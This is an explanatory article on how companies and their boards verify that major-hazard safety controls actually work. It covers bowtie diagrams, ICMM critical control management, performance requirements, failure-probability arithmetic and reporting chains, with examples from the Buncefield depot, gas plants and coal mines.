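# How senior managers verify that major-hazard controls are working

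## Why the absence of accidents tells managers little about major hazards

A major hazard is a source of harm that can kill many people, or cause very large damage, in a single rare event. Oil and gas production, chemical manufacture, mining and power generation all have major hazards. An explosion at a fertiliser factory on the edge of Toulouse in 2001 killed 31 people, injured more than 2,500 and seriously damaged about 10,000 homes, according to the OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012), a guide for company leaders.

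Companies manage major hazards with a fairly small number of controls, such as valves, alarms, roof supports, and specific actions that people take at specific moments. Chief executives and board members are responsible for these controls but seldom see them. They rely on reports from subordinates and on the accident record, but a clean record is much weaker evidence that major-hazard controls are working than most people expect.

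### The basic terms, in one gas plant

For example, a plant that processes natural gas might hold it under high pressure in a steel vessel. If the pressure rises too far, a sensor triggers a valve that shuts the inlet pipe. If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve opens and sends gas to a flare, which burns it at a safe distance. If gas escapes anyway, detectors sound an alarm and the staff go to a shelter.

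Much of the vocabulary for describing such a plant appears in *Critical Control Management*, a 2015 guide from the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an association of large mining companies. The guide describes, for the mining industry, a method that other high-hazard industries already used. The table gives the main terms, with definitions close to ICMM's.

| Term | Meaning | In the gas plant |
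|---|---|---|
| Major hazard | A source of harm that can kill many people or cause very large damage in one rare event | Flammable gas under pressure |
| Unwanted event | The moment when people lose control of the hazard | Gas escapes from the vessel |
| Control | An act, object or system that by itself prevents an unwanted event or limits its consequences | The shutdown valve with its sensor; the relief valve; the move to the shelter |
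| Critical control | A control whose failure would greatly raise the risk even if the others worked | The shutdown valve |
| Performance requirement | A written, measurable statement of what a control must do and how reliably | The valve closes fully within ten seconds of the signal, in at least 99 tests out of 100 |
| Verification | Checking whether a control meets its performance requirement in practice | A technician sends the signal and times the valve |
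| Assurance | Grounds for trusting the verification itself, usually from people who do not own the control | An engineer from outside the plant watches some of the tests and compares them with the log |

ICMM defines a control more narrowly than everyday speech does, leaving out procedures, rules, training, supervision and maintenance plans. Training may help the technician test the valve properly, but it does not stop gas. Engineers usually set out controls on a bowtie, a diagram with causes on the left, the unwanted event in the middle and consequences on the right. People in the process industries often say "barrier" where miners say "control". In April 2026, ICMM published an updated guide that combines its 2015 guide with the companion guide on implementation (Nkomfe, 2026, *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety*).

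The UK offshore oil and gas industry swaps the meanings that mining companies give to "assurance" and "verification". Offshore, assurance is the operator's own checking, and verification is a check of that checking by an independent and competent person. Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018) defines the terms this way, and Nawaz (2025), in *Next Generation Verifiers*, still uses them with these meanings. *Verification*, a page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK safety regulator, describes a statutory duty on operators to have a verification scheme and keep it under review. An executive who reads a North Sea "verification" report is therefore reading what a mining company would call assurance, because a mining company's "verification" reports come from the people who run the equipment.

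### Process safety and personal safety

People at the gas plant also slip on wet steps, fall from ladders and cut their hands. Safety specialists call preventing such accidents personal safety, and preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases process safety. Process safety traditionally meant keeping dangerous substances inside pipes and tanks. In *Process Safety Management* (2022), a discussion paper for the mining safety commissioner in Queensland, Australia, the consultancy Noetic prefers a broader definition based on loss of control of a hazardous material or energy, because a mine roof can fall without anything leaking. The term "major hazard" can cover more than process safety. Noetic's example is the collapse of an iron-ore loader at a port, which involves no hazardous substance.

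Workers can usually check the controls on everyday hazards more easily than those on major hazards. Someone who drives a truck or works at height can directly observe the brakes or the harness. But miners underground often cannot judge whether the ventilation system is moving enough air or whether the engineers designed the roof support correctly. They depend on other people's calculations and inspections, and so does everyone senior to them.

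Personal injuries also happen more often than major accidents, and because they occur every month, they fill the monthly report. In the experience of Noetic's consultants, personal injuries were often more visible than catastrophic hazards, even in organisations with established methods for monitoring catastrophic risk. Managers can then mistake a falling injury rate for evidence about the risk of explosions.

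CIM Magazine's *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls* (2026) reported that ICMM's 26 member companies had 2.21 recordable injuries per million hours worked in 2025, the lowest rate on record and less than half the 5.07 of 2012. In the same year 39 workers died, a third of them in two events: a fall of ground in Chile that killed six and a sudden underground inrush in Indonesia that killed seven. ICMM found no consistent correlation between companies' injury rates and their fatality rates. Fourteen members had no deaths, and five of those had injury rates above the average. A board therefore cannot infer one rate from the other, although with only 39 deaths across 26 companies, chance could hide a modest link between them.

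### The arithmetic of rare events

Injury rates are at least based on thousands of cases. Major accidents at a single plant are so rare that the usual count is zero, which gives managers little information about the risk.

Suppose that the true rate of major accidents at the gas plant is one in 100 plant-years, a plant-year being one plant running for one year. For an accident that could kill dozens of people this is a bad rate; a company with 30 such plants would expect an accident about every three years. Assume that the rate stays constant and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* years without an accident is then

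(1 − 0.01)^*n*

A dangerous plant with a 1% chance of a major accident each year has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of going ten years without one. It would have to run for 69 years before the chance of at least one accident passed 50%.

A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of a major accident each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. For a plant ten times safer, the chance is 99%. A director who initially thought a plant equally likely to be either kind should, after ten years without a major accident, be only about 52% confident that it is the safer kind.

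How long a clean record would be long enough? To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the run must be so long that a plant with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 20 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 3,000

Showing with 95% confidence that major accidents happen less than once per 1,000 plant-years takes about 3,000 plant-years without one. A company with 30 plants would need a century to accumulate that record. If one accident happened in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4,700 plant-years.

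Pooling the accident-free years of thirty plants assumes that the plants are alike and that they don't change over time. Both assumptions make the record look more reassuring than it is. The plants differ in age and design, so the pooled total overstates how much is known about the worst of them. HSE also warns in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), its guide for senior managers in the chemical industry, that most systems and procedures deteriorate over time. Accident-free years from long ago may therefore reflect equipment in better condition than it is in now.

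Redundancy, meaning more than one control against the same event, makes failures even harder to notice. Suppose that the pressure in the vessel surges about once a year, and that the shutdown valve and the relief valve each fail one time in ten, independently. (Real valves should do far better, but round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) Gas escapes only if both fail, which happens about once in 100 years. If the relief valve then rusts shut, the accident rate rises tenfold, to one in ten years, yet the plant still has a better than even chance of six years in a row without an accident, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53. Nothing in those six years would reveal the fault, because the relief valve is needed only when the shutdown valve fails. A technician who tested the relief valve would find the fault the same day, but without a test the first sign of it would be a gas release.

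ICMM also concludes in its guide that companies must not take the absence of accidents as evidence that controls are working, because when one control fails, another may still prevent an accident.

HSE observes that after the same system failure, chance alone often determines whether the outcome is minor or catastrophic. Noetic gives the example of two Queensland coal mines. Fires and explosions at North Goonyella in 2018 hurt nobody but cost a great deal of money, while the accident at Grosvenor in 2020 seriously injured five workers. Noetic argues that catastrophic events have similar causes however much harm they do, so a manager who grades them by casualties will learn the wrong lesson from those that happened to hurt nobody.

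### What quiet years do to attention

A clean record affects what people do as well as what they believe. Andrew Hopkins's *Mining industry fatality statistics* (2023) traces this effect through ICMM's annual reports. ICMM counted 360 deaths in the first five years of its 2012–2022 series and 459 in the last five. The later figure includes 250 workers who were among the 270 people killed in 2019 when a dam holding mine waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil. Without those workers, it is about 210. Safety therefore appears to have got worse or much better over the decade, depending on whether the collapse is counted. ICMM reported the improving trend and treated 2019 as an exception.

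Hopkins finds neither trend satisfactory, because attention to waste dams disappeared along with the exception. ICMM's reports for 2019 and 2020 gave the dams special attention, but the reports for 2021 and 2022 had nothing on policies for managing them, because no one had died in a dam failure in those years. He says companies commonly respond to a disaster with intense effort, then come to see the new precautions as onerous and expensive, and gradually abandon them. He cites some evidence that this cycle takes roughly ten years in oil and gas. Even the dangerous gas plant would probably go about that long without a major accident.

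His remedy is to count precursors, events that come before a major accident and happen more often. Air traffic controllers count every occasion on which two aircraft come closer than the specified separation. Most of these occasions carry almost no risk of collision, but controllers treat any rise in the number as a matter of great concern. Petrochemical companies count leaks in a similar way, but a major oil or chemical company may have only one or two of its largest leaks in a year, which is again too few for a change from one year to the next to mean anything.

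For a single site, Hopkins recommends counting failures of critical controls. A critical control that misses its performance requirement has, by definition, already raised the risk, even if nothing has leaked. HSE similarly recommends that chemical companies pair lagging indicators, which count failures that have already happened, with leading indicators, which are routine checks that the important parts of a control system are working.

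ICMM classified the main control failure in 26 fatal mining incidents from 2025. According to CIM Magazine, the failure was ineffective execution of a control in 19 incidents, inadequate design in five, and an absent or unidentified control in two. The figures cover only fatal incidents, so they cannot show how often controls fail without consequence. But in most of these incidents, a list of controls would have looked complete. To know whether a major hazard is under control, managers have to find out what condition its controls are in now.

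### From the board to the valve

Finding out is harder the higher one sits. ICMM's guide includes a sample plan for one control, the sealed, pressurised cab that keeps diesel exhaust away from the driver of an underground mining machine, and it names who does what:

- A maintenance supervisor carries out the verification, in this case a review of maintenance and calibration records, and sends a summary each week to the owner of the control.
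- The owner, the mine's maintenance superintendent, reads these summaries and reports to the mine manager.
- The mine manager, who owns the unwanted event as a whole, reviews the reports monthly and decides what to do.

ICMM offers the intervals only as examples, and they matter less than two other features of the plan. The supervisor at the bottom reads records about the cab, so the mine manager receives a summary of a summary of paperwork. All three people also belong to the line of command that runs the mine and must meet its production targets.

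The sample plan stops at the mine manager. A large company may also have a regional head, a chief operating officer, a chief executive and a board committee above that, and people at each level have more sites to oversee and less time for each. By the time news of the cab, or of the gas plant's shutdown valve, reaches the board, it may be only part of one coloured square. HSE calls directors and senior managers the main customers for information about whether risks are under control. OECD lists absent or inadequate information for strategic decisions, including the monitoring of safety indicators at board level, as a recurrent failing in past accidents. HSE reports that when a major accident exposes failed systems, senior managers are often surprised, having "sincerely believed that the controls were functioning as designed".

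The UK offshore regime gives senior managers another source of information, one that partly bypasses the chain of command. HSE's *Effective implementation of offshore verification requirements* (2012), which draws on the regulator's inspections, recommends that senior managers meet the independent checkers regularly, ask them for annual reports on the equipment and give them a clear way to escalate findings that the site has not resolved. This addresses the concern that people may judge their own work too kindly, but senior managers are still relying on reports about equipment they have not seen.

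An executive can visit the plant and watch the technician send the signal and time the valve, but that verifies only one valve on one day. For every other control in the company, the executive has only what other people have written. It remains to be shown whether a report can let an executive verify a control, or only trust someone else who has verified it.

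## How bowtie analysis turns an accident scenario into controls that can be checked

A site can verify its controls only after deciding which ones it relies on and what each must do. Many high-hazard companies record those decisions on bowtie diagrams. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) traces the diagram to the chemical company ICI and to Australian training courses in the 1980s. It spread after the public inquiry into the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, criticised the industry's understanding of its own hazards. Shell then developed the method further and produced the first software for it.

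Other companies wrote internal rules and rarely published them. In the experience of Manton and colleagues, the resulting diagrams range from excellent to abysmal. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) set out common rules. The book came from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry. Manton and several of his co-authors sat on the committee that advised on it. Manton and colleagues work through the example of a petrol tank that overflows, as one did in December 2005 at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

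### Drawing the diagram

Suppose that a terminal fills a storage tank from a pipeline. The tank is 25 metres across and 15 metres high, and petrol arrives at 900 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises about 3 centimetres a minute. An operator, a maintenance technician and several engineers meet to draw the bowtie. They might start with sticky notes on a large sheet of paper, because they will move things around a good deal. They work in this order:

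1. They describe the hazard, including its scale and place. "Petrol" is too vague to lead to specific controls, whereas "7,000 cubic metres of petrol in a tank beside an industrial estate" tells the team what it is dealing with.
2. They name the unwanted event at the centre of the diagram, which the process industries call the top event. Here, petrol overflows from the tank. Nothing has caught fire yet, so there is still time to prevent the worst.
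3. They list the worst credible consequences, assuming for the moment that no controls exist. A cloud of petrol vapour could explode and kill people nearby, or petrol could soak into the ground and reach drinking water.
4. They list the causes that could make the tank overflow.
5. They place controls on the lines between causes, unwanted event and consequences.
6. They ask what could weaken each control and what the site does to prevent that.

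Manton and colleagues identify consequences before causes because a team that knows how bad the event could be can define the causes more easily. Each cause has to be specific and enough by itself to produce the unwanted event if there were no controls. In a companion paper, *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book* (2017), they give "operator error" as an example of a poor cause. It could mean almost anything, so nobody can design a control against it. A better cause is that the pipeline delivers more petrol than the tank has room for.

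The rule also means that the failure of a control cannot be a cause. Failed brakes do no harm on a parked car, because the danger comes from driving at speed. Similarly, a broken level alarm does not fill a tank. Teams that list broken alarms among the causes count the same equipment twice, once as a danger and once as a protection.

The team might identify three controls on the line from "delivery exceeds the room in the tank" to "petrol overflows". An active control, meaning one that has to respond to something, needs a part to detect the problem, another to decide what to do and a third to act.

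| Control | Detects | Decides | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine level control | Tank gauge | Control system | Inlet valve closes at the planned level |
| Alarm and operator response | High-level sensor, which sounds an alarm 60 cm below the rim | Operator | Operator closes the inlet valve |
| Automatic trip | Separate switch, 30 cm below the rim | Electronic logic unit | Separate shutdown valve closes |

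On the other side of the diagram, the terminal may have gas detectors that prompt people to evacuate. It will also have a bund, a wall around the tank that holds spilled liquid. The bund is a passive control, which works simply by being there, but it can still fail. At Buncefield, burning petrol melted the sealant between the bund's concrete sections, and the liquid escaped and harmed an aquifer used for drinking water. Nobody died, because the explosion happened at 06:01 on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was empty. That timing was chance, so it does not belong on the bowtie as a control.

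The team then asks how each control could stop working. The alarm and operator response could fail because the alarm is broken and nobody has noticed, or because the operator does not respond properly. Manton and colleagues list four reasons for the operator's failure: not seeing the alarm, not knowing what to do, not being physically fit to do it, or not being in the right state of mind to do it. The site guards against these with a clear alarm display, a defined response, fitness checks and supervision. The CCPS and Energy Institute book calls such measures "degradation controls", but "supporting measures" is a safer name because "control" has a narrower meaning here.

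A team that wants more detail can draw a second, smaller bowtie in which the unwanted event is the failure of the alarm response. This can uncover problems that the main diagram doesn't show, such as operators who stop reacting to alarms because there are so many. But each further layer adds less information and makes the diagram harder to read.

### What counts as a control

Teams tend to put too many controls on a bowtie. A conference paper by Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), also called *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, reproduces a drilling contractor's bowtie for well control, with 20 supposed controls before the unwanted event and 32 after it. A manager who saw 52 controls might well conclude that a blowout was impossible. The two main sets of tests for a valid control are meant to shorten such lists.

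Under the decision tree in ICMM's 2015 *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide*, an item is a control only if it meets three conditions. It must be a human act, an object or a system. It must prevent an unwanted event or limit its consequences. People must also be able to specify, observe, measure and audit its performance.

The CCPS and Energy Institute book requires a control to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective control can by itself stop a cause from leading to the unwanted event or, on the other side of the diagram, can substantially reduce the consequences. It must be big, strong and fast enough. An independent control does not depend on the cause or on another control on the same line. Johnson and colleagues say that, under these rules, a line from a cause normally carries one to five controls.

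Under the independence test, the team should count the routine level control and the alarm on the tank's bowtie as one control if both read the same gauge, because a stuck gauge would disable both. The same applies to the operator's shutdown and the automatic trip if both use the same valve. ICMM's three questions would not reveal this, because each control could have measurable performance and still share a part with another.

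"Effective" is also harder to apply to the right-hand side. Manton and colleagues mention a water curtain for ammonia leaks that works for only half of wind directions, and cuts the effects by 70% when it does. If all wind directions are equally likely, it cuts the effects by about a third on average. Manton and colleagues would still allow a team to include it if it is important. Readers of the diagram need to know that this control is much weaker than the others, but its box has no room for that information.

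Operator training fails both sets of tests because, like the technician's training at the gas plant, it stops nothing by itself, even though a terminal can count how many operators passed a course. A written filling procedure fails for the same reason. The act it describes, such as an operator closing a valve when the alarm sounds, may be a control, but the document is not. A management plan lists controls and assigns work, and cannot stop the flow of petrol either. ICMM also excludes risk-assessment techniques and programmes that observe workers' behaviour.

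Manton and colleagues exclude training, procedures and competence from the main line but call them vital to the controls they support. They also argue that operators do far more to prevent overflows than to cause them. Training is off the main line because it cannot stop a cause from leading to the unwanted event. It appears instead next to the particular failure that it is supposed to prevent. If the entry reads "Training, so that the operator knows which valve to close within ten minutes of this alarm", somebody can check it by asking an operator on the night shift, whereas "Training" by itself invites the answer that everyone has been on the course.

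Another reason to monitor supporting measures is that one of them usually supports many controls. The same maintenance crew may calibrate every level switch at the terminal. If the crew uses the wrong method, switches that look independent on the bowtie can all be wrong at the same time.

### Choosing the critical few

Johnson and colleagues estimate that a major refinery or chemical plant probably needs 20 to 30 bowties. If each had only ten controls, the plant would have 200 to 300, far more than a senior manager could follow. ICMM recommends picking out the critical ones. The companion *Critical Control Management Implementation Guide* bases this approach on the assumptions that the mining industry already knows most of its major unwanted events and the controls for them, that most serious accidents come from poor implementation of known controls, and that people can monitor a short list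 more rigorously than a long one.

ICMM suggests asking several questions to find the critical controls. Is the control crucial to preventing the event or limiting its consequences? Does another control back it up? Would its failure significantly raise the risk despite the other controls? Does it appear in several places on one bowtie, or on several bowties? ICMM also reproduces a decision tree from the mining company BHP Billiton, which includes the question of whether the control is independent.

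At the terminal, the bund clearly qualifies as a critical control because nothing else stands between an overflow and the ground. The automatic trip is also a strong candidate because it is the last control before the overflow and works without the gauge or the operator. The alarm and operator response is more debatable. ICMM includes one member company's method that grades controls from 1 to 6. Controls that rely on people's skill and judgement get no more than a 3, which is too low for the most severe events, while automatic equipment can reach 6. A control that people carry out under a documented and verified system can reach 5, so the same operator response could be adequate at one terminal and inadequate at another. ICMM says there is no single right answer to which controls are critical, because it depends on the company and the site.

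If the controls on a line are independent, losing a more reliable one raises the risk more. Losing a control that fails on one demand in 20 makes the overflow 20 times more likely, while losing one that fails on one demand in two only doubles the likelihood. Controls that meet the definition of "critical" therefore tend to be the most reliable ones, which people are least likely to worry about.

A company that monitors only the short list of critical controls can miss a large rise in risk. If the terminal treats the trip as critical and the alarm response as ordinary, and operators who used to miss one alarm in 20 start missing one in two, an overflow becomes ten times as likely while every critical control still meets its requirement. The company therefore still needs to check the other controls, though less often.

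### One performance requirement in full

A critical control needs a performance requirement precise enough that two people who test it will agree on the result. Joseph (2021), in *Use of Live Barrier Models to Manage Risk*, gives an example from a liquefied natural gas company in Trinidad and Tobago. Each fire-water pump must supply water at its design capacity and pressure within 30 seconds of the start signal, and must run for at least two hours. The company checks this by testing the pump and reviewing records to see whether earlier tests were done on time with acceptable results.

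ICMM's template for the sealed cab of a mining machine adds two further entries. The first is a target, that every inspection is satisfactory or the repair is finished before the truck goes back to work. The second is a trigger for action, that 5% of inspections find ventilation problems which nobody has resolved before the truck returns. With the same headings, the tank's automatic trip might have this entry (the figures are illustrative):

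| Heading | Automatic overfill trip |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of instrumentation |
| Objective | Stop a delivery before petrol reaches the rim, without help from the operator or the tank gauge |
| Performance requirement | When petrol reaches 30 cm below the rim, the shutdown valve closes fully within 60 seconds, against the full flow of the pipeline. Averaged over the time between tests, the trip fails on no more than 5 demands in 100 |
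| Supporting measures | Inspection and cleaning of the switch; a second technician confirms the settings after any maintenance |
| Verification | Once a year a technician raises the liquid level at the switch and times the valve |
| Target | Every test passes, or the repair is finished before the next delivery |
| Trigger | No deliveries into a tank whose trip is out of service or overdue for its test; a design review if more than 4 of the company's 40 trips fail in one year |

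The 60-second closing time is based on how fast the tank fills. The level rises 3 centimetres a minute, so a valve that closes in a minute leaves 27 of the 30 centimetres unused. This margin allows for a slightly misplaced switch or a somewhat faster delivery.

The verification entry requires the technician to raise the liquid rather than press a button. Sending an electronic signal and watching the valve, as the technician at the gas plant did, tests the logic unit and the valve but not whether the switch detects the liquid. Johnson and colleagues say a common mistake on bowties is to list a piece of equipment by itself, such as a shutdown valve without its sensor. This mistake carries over into testing because people test the equipment listed on the diagram.

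### How often the control will fail

Whether the trip meets the requirement of 5 failures in 100 demands depends on how often the technician tests it. The trip is idle most of the time, so if its switch jams in March, nobody finds out until the next test or the next excessive delivery. Engineers therefore calculate the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the control is broken at a random moment when someone needs it.

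Let λ be the number of such hidden failures per year and *T* the time between tests in years. Just after a test, the chance that the control has failed is zero. As long as λ*T* is small, the chance grows roughly in a straight line and reaches λ*T* just before the next test. The average of a straight line from zero to λ*T* is half its final height:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* ÷ 2

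If a control fails 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years on average, testing it yearly gives a 0.05 chance that it fails when needed (0.1 × 1 ÷ 2). Testing it every two years gives a 0.1 chance. A manager who postpones a yearly test by a year to save money therefore doubles the chance that the control fails when needed.

Managers can also use the formula to check the failure rate against test results. Just before a yearly test, the chance that a trip has failed is about 0.1, twice the average over the year, so a company with 40 trips should expect to find about four broken each year. The trigger in the table is based on this number. Counts this small vary by chance, and even if the true rate were exactly 0.1 a year, the company would find more than four broken trips in about one year in three. A review triggered by five failures will therefore sometimes find nothing wrong with the design,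 and finding only two in a year is weak evidence that the trips have improved.

All of this assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test finds every fault, and that the technician leaves the control working. The last assumption was false at Buncefield. According to Manton and colleagues, after maintenance a few months before the explosion, the tank's shut-off switch was effectively set to act when the level was low instead of dangerously high. More frequent maintenance of that kind would have created more chances to make the same mistake.

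For two controls, the simplest calculation multiplies the two probabilities. If each fails on 5% of demands and they are independent, both fail on

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or one demand in 400. Now suppose that a tenth of each control's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a wrong calibration or a power cut. The shared failures contribute 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The remaining failures, 0.045 for each control, still coincide only by chance:

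0.005 + 0.045 × 0.045 ≈ 0.007

Both controls now fail together on about one demand in 140, and nearly three-quarters of that risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a third control of the same type, exposed to the same cause, would lower the figure only to about one in 200. If all three were independent, it would be one in 8,000. A different kind of control, maintained by other people, would reduce the risk much more than a third of the same type.

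The timing of tests also matters, even for controls with no shared cause of failure. If technicians test both trips on the same day each year, both are most likely to have failed in the same weeks, and the chance that both have failed averages about 0.0033. Testing them six months apart lowers it to about 0.0021. The change costs little, but it only reduces failures that coincide by chance, and a shared cause can still disable both trips.

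The "tenth" is the weak point in such calculations. The bowtie does not contain it, and a company with only a few controls cannot measure it reliably from its own failures. Managers who read that two controls give a risk of 0.0025 should ask what the engineers assumed about shared causes, because that assumption can matter more than either control's failure rate.

### The systems-theory objection

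So far, every accident on the diagram has required something to break. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks this leaves out too much. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that most safety engineering tools, including the bowtie, are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Computers now run much of the equipment, people do different work, and plants have grown. She thinks preventing losses in such systems requires a wider idea of what causes an accident.

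Her own model, STAMP, treats safety as keeping a system within limits while it changes. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), an essay on her work, quotes her description of an accident as the result of a feedback process that fails to maintain safety as performance changes over time to meet many goals. The system includes the people and organisations who set limits and receive information about them, as well as physical equipment such as valves.

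Suppose the pipeline feeds two tanks at once, and the automatic trip on the second tank works correctly and closes its valve. The whole flow now goes into the first tank. Its level rises 6 centimetres a minute instead of 3, so the operator has five minutes between the alarm and the trip instead of ten. If the operator needs eight minutes to reach the valve, the alarm response no longer works as a control, even though the alarm sounds on time, the operator follows the procedure, and each piece of equipment meets its performance requirement. The first tank's own trip would probably still prevent an overflow, but the interaction between the tanks has removed a control.

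A user of bowties could reply that the diagram summarises the controls a site relies on, whatever event requires them, and does not have to describe how accidents unfold. A team that knew about the connected tanks could add "flow diverted from the other tank" to the diagram as a cause, and would then see that the operator has too little time to respond. Johnson and colleagues treat the bowtie as only one part of managing risk, alongside a wider safety management system. They recommend starting each bowtie review by asking whether the demands on the controls have changed, for example because throughput has increased.

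The reply is fair, but only if the team already knows about the diverted flow. The drawing procedure doesn't lead them to it, because they consider the causes one line at a time, for one tank. The independence test comes closest, but it checks whether controls share parts, not whether one control working can make it harder for another to work. It seems reasonable to use a bowtie to record what a site depends on and another analysis, perhaps one built on STAMP, to look for interactions. Leveson's objection is strongest where software connects many parts of a plant, and weaker for a simple tank with a switch and a wall around it.

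### Intended controls and working controls

A bowtie shows which controls a site intends to have, but it does not by itself show whether they work. An accurate bowtie of the Buncefield tank, drawn just before the explosion, would have included its shut-off switch whether or not the switch worked. In October 2009, less than four years later, a very similar accident happened at the Caribbean Petroleum Corporation. Manton and colleagues report that the tanks there had no overfill shut-off switch, that the level gauges failed frequently and that the gauges' connections to the control room did not work. A careful team could have found the missing switch by drawing a bowtie, but would have needed to inspect the gauges to find out that they were failing.

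Some companies colour each control on the diagram to show its current condition, but the colours are reliable only if the checks behind them are. Johnson and colleagues warn that drawing and updating bowties does not reduce the risk. The risk falls only when people repair or strengthen a weakened control, or install another.

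## How checks on controls are made and reported up to the board

Many underground coal mines use a longwall shearer, a machine that moves along the coal face and cuts it with steel picks on rotating drums. A blunt pick rubs against the rock, and if the rock contains a lot of quartz, the rubbing can throw sparks into air that contains methane. Keeping the picks sharp is therefore a control against an underground explosion. ICMM uses this example in the 2015 implementation guide to show how a company it calls East Coast Coal checks a control and reports the results upward.

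ICMM's method has nine steps. Steps 1 to 4 produce a short list of critical controls, and steps 5 to 9 cover checking them, reporting on them and responding when they fail.

### One control, from the coal face upward

Step 5 sets the performance requirement. East Coast Coal held a workshop that included first-line supervisors, who knew the controls in practice. The company's requirement that picks be sharp enough to prevent sparking is too vague to test, so it added a template of acceptable pick shapes. An inspector compares each pick with the template and replaces any that does not fall between two markers. If 5% of inspections find picks beyond the limit, the company must stop work, review the control or investigate.

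Step 6 names the people responsible. ICMM suggests this chain:

| Who | Part in the chain | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Checks the control, or oversees the check | Regular |
| Line manager | Owns the critical control | Reports weekly |
| Mine manager | Owns the unwanted event | Reviews reports monthly |
| Chief operating officer | Combines the reports from all sites | Not specified |
| Chief executive and leadership team | Discuss the state of the critical controls | Quarterly |
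| Board | Receives the leadership team's report | Twice a year |

Most of the working group at first expected the health and safety department to do the checking. The department's representative disagreed, and the group accepted the argument of the senior manager sponsoring the project that every line manager's job includes checking that people do the work as intended. Internal auditors would separately test the checks for the audit and risk committee. Some members worried about telling the leadership team and the board what to do. The chief operating officer replied that neither body knew what it needed to do and that both would welcome a proposal.

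News of worn picks can take about ten months to reach the board. This happens if the picks wear out just after a weekly report and each later report just misses the next meeting, so that the news waits a week, a month, three months and then six months. If the meetings fall at random, the average delay is about five months. A board that meets twice a year can judge whether the system works, but other people have to deal with the worn picks.

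In step 7, each site adapts the plan to its own conditions. The mine in the example had a lot of quartz in the rock above the coal, so the site team added rock sampling every 50 metres. Someone in the working group worried that a site might decide on its own that it did not need a control, so the company required senior managers to sign off any significant change.

Step 8 is the checking and reporting itself. The line manager reviewed the records and found several problems:

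- Shearer 5 was overdue for an inspection.
- Maintenance staff had delayed the maintenance inspections of shearers 6, 7 and 8, along with all other shearer maintenance, for three weeks, because of urgent work on the ventilation system.
- Samples showed that quartz levels were still high enough for a high risk of sparking.

The line manager's weekly report rated the control red, the worst of three colours. It listed the overdue inspection and the delays but left out the quartz, and it attributed the delays to work on "other critical systems" without naming the ventilation. In the next report up, which covered the overall explosion risk, the only comment beside the picks was an instruction to clear the maintenance backlog. Ventilation dilutes methane, so the mine may have had blunt picks, sparking rock and weaker ventilation at the same time. A mine manager who read only this second report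 could not have known this.

ICMM presents these reports as an example of how to do the job. Yet two rounds of ordinary summarising removed the facts a mine manager would need to decide whether to keep cutting coal, even though nobody hid anything and the colour was correct.

Both reports also omit how many picks were worn. The company's trigger depends on what inspections find, so a mine that falls behind on them could stay below 5% for longer than one that keeps up. Counting each missed inspection as a failed one would prevent this.

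Step 9 is the response to a failed control. ICMM's options include shutting down part of the operation or slowing production while investigators look for the cause. Investigators should also ask whether the checks could have revealed the problem in time, and whether the company needs to look for the same fault at other sites. ICMM's example of a gradual failure is workers taking longer and longer to drain rainwater from a bund during the wet season, so that it can hold less and less of a spill.

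ICMM also allows a company to respond by removing a control's critical status. This may be right if the control was never critical, but it also takes a failing control off the report even though no one has repaired it. Anyone whose results would improve should therefore not approve the change.

### What the 2026 edition changed

ICMM published its new edition in April 2026, after deaths at its member companies had generally been increasing since 2021, according to Mining Weekly's *ICMM calls for reinforcement of risk prevention efforts* (2026). The new edition merges the two 2015 guides, has more on planning, governance, accountability and the involvement of leaders, and sets stronger criteria for verifying controls, Nkomfe reports. It also covers staffing, training and performance monitoring, and includes case studies from member companies, according to *ICMM unveils updated safety framework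 for global mining operations* (Canadian Mining Journal Staff, 2026).

The maturity assessments and readiness checks in the 2026 edition help a company judge how well it manages its critical controls and whether it is ready to start. Both articles describe them as new, but ICMM had already put a maturity chart in its 2015 good practice guide and recommended it to companies unsure whether they were ready. The chart has five stages, from little interest in controls to checking them as part of normal work. The articles describe more guidance around the checks, and neither mentions a change in who reports to whom.

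### Four questions that a check can answer

A report that a control has been "verified" can mean several things, depending on the question that the check answered. For the shutdown valve at a gas plant, the questions would be:

- **Does it exist?** The pipe has a valve of the right type, with a sensor.
- **Is it in use?** Nobody has bypassed the sensor or left the valve locked open after maintenance.
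- **Does it work when tested?** The valve closes within ten seconds of the signal.
- **Would it work in the accident?** The valve closes against the full flow of escaping gas, even if a fire has reached its cables.

Managers cannot assume that a control works because it is installed, or that it still works because it passed its last test. The shut-off switch on the Buncefield tank was installed but would not have worked. A valve can pass its yearly test and be useless the next day because a technician has bypassed it.

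People at different levels tend to answer different questions:

| Who | Usual check | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or technician | Looks at the control before a shift, uses it, or tests it | It exists and is in use; it works when tested |
| Supervisor | Watches the work and reads inspection records | It is in use; the tests took place |
| Manager | Reads summaries; reviews procedures and maintenance systems | People below report that the checks took place |
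| Executive | Reads combined reports; occasionally visits | Managers report no problem; on a visit, one control exists and is in use |
| Independent verifier | Watches a sample of tests; examines the design | The sampled controls work when tested; the design suits accident conditions |

This is the usual pattern, though an executive can ask to see a test. The most senior people seldom answer first-hand the questions that matter most in an accident, which are about testing and accident conditions. An executive who hears that people have verified every critical control should ask which question they answered.

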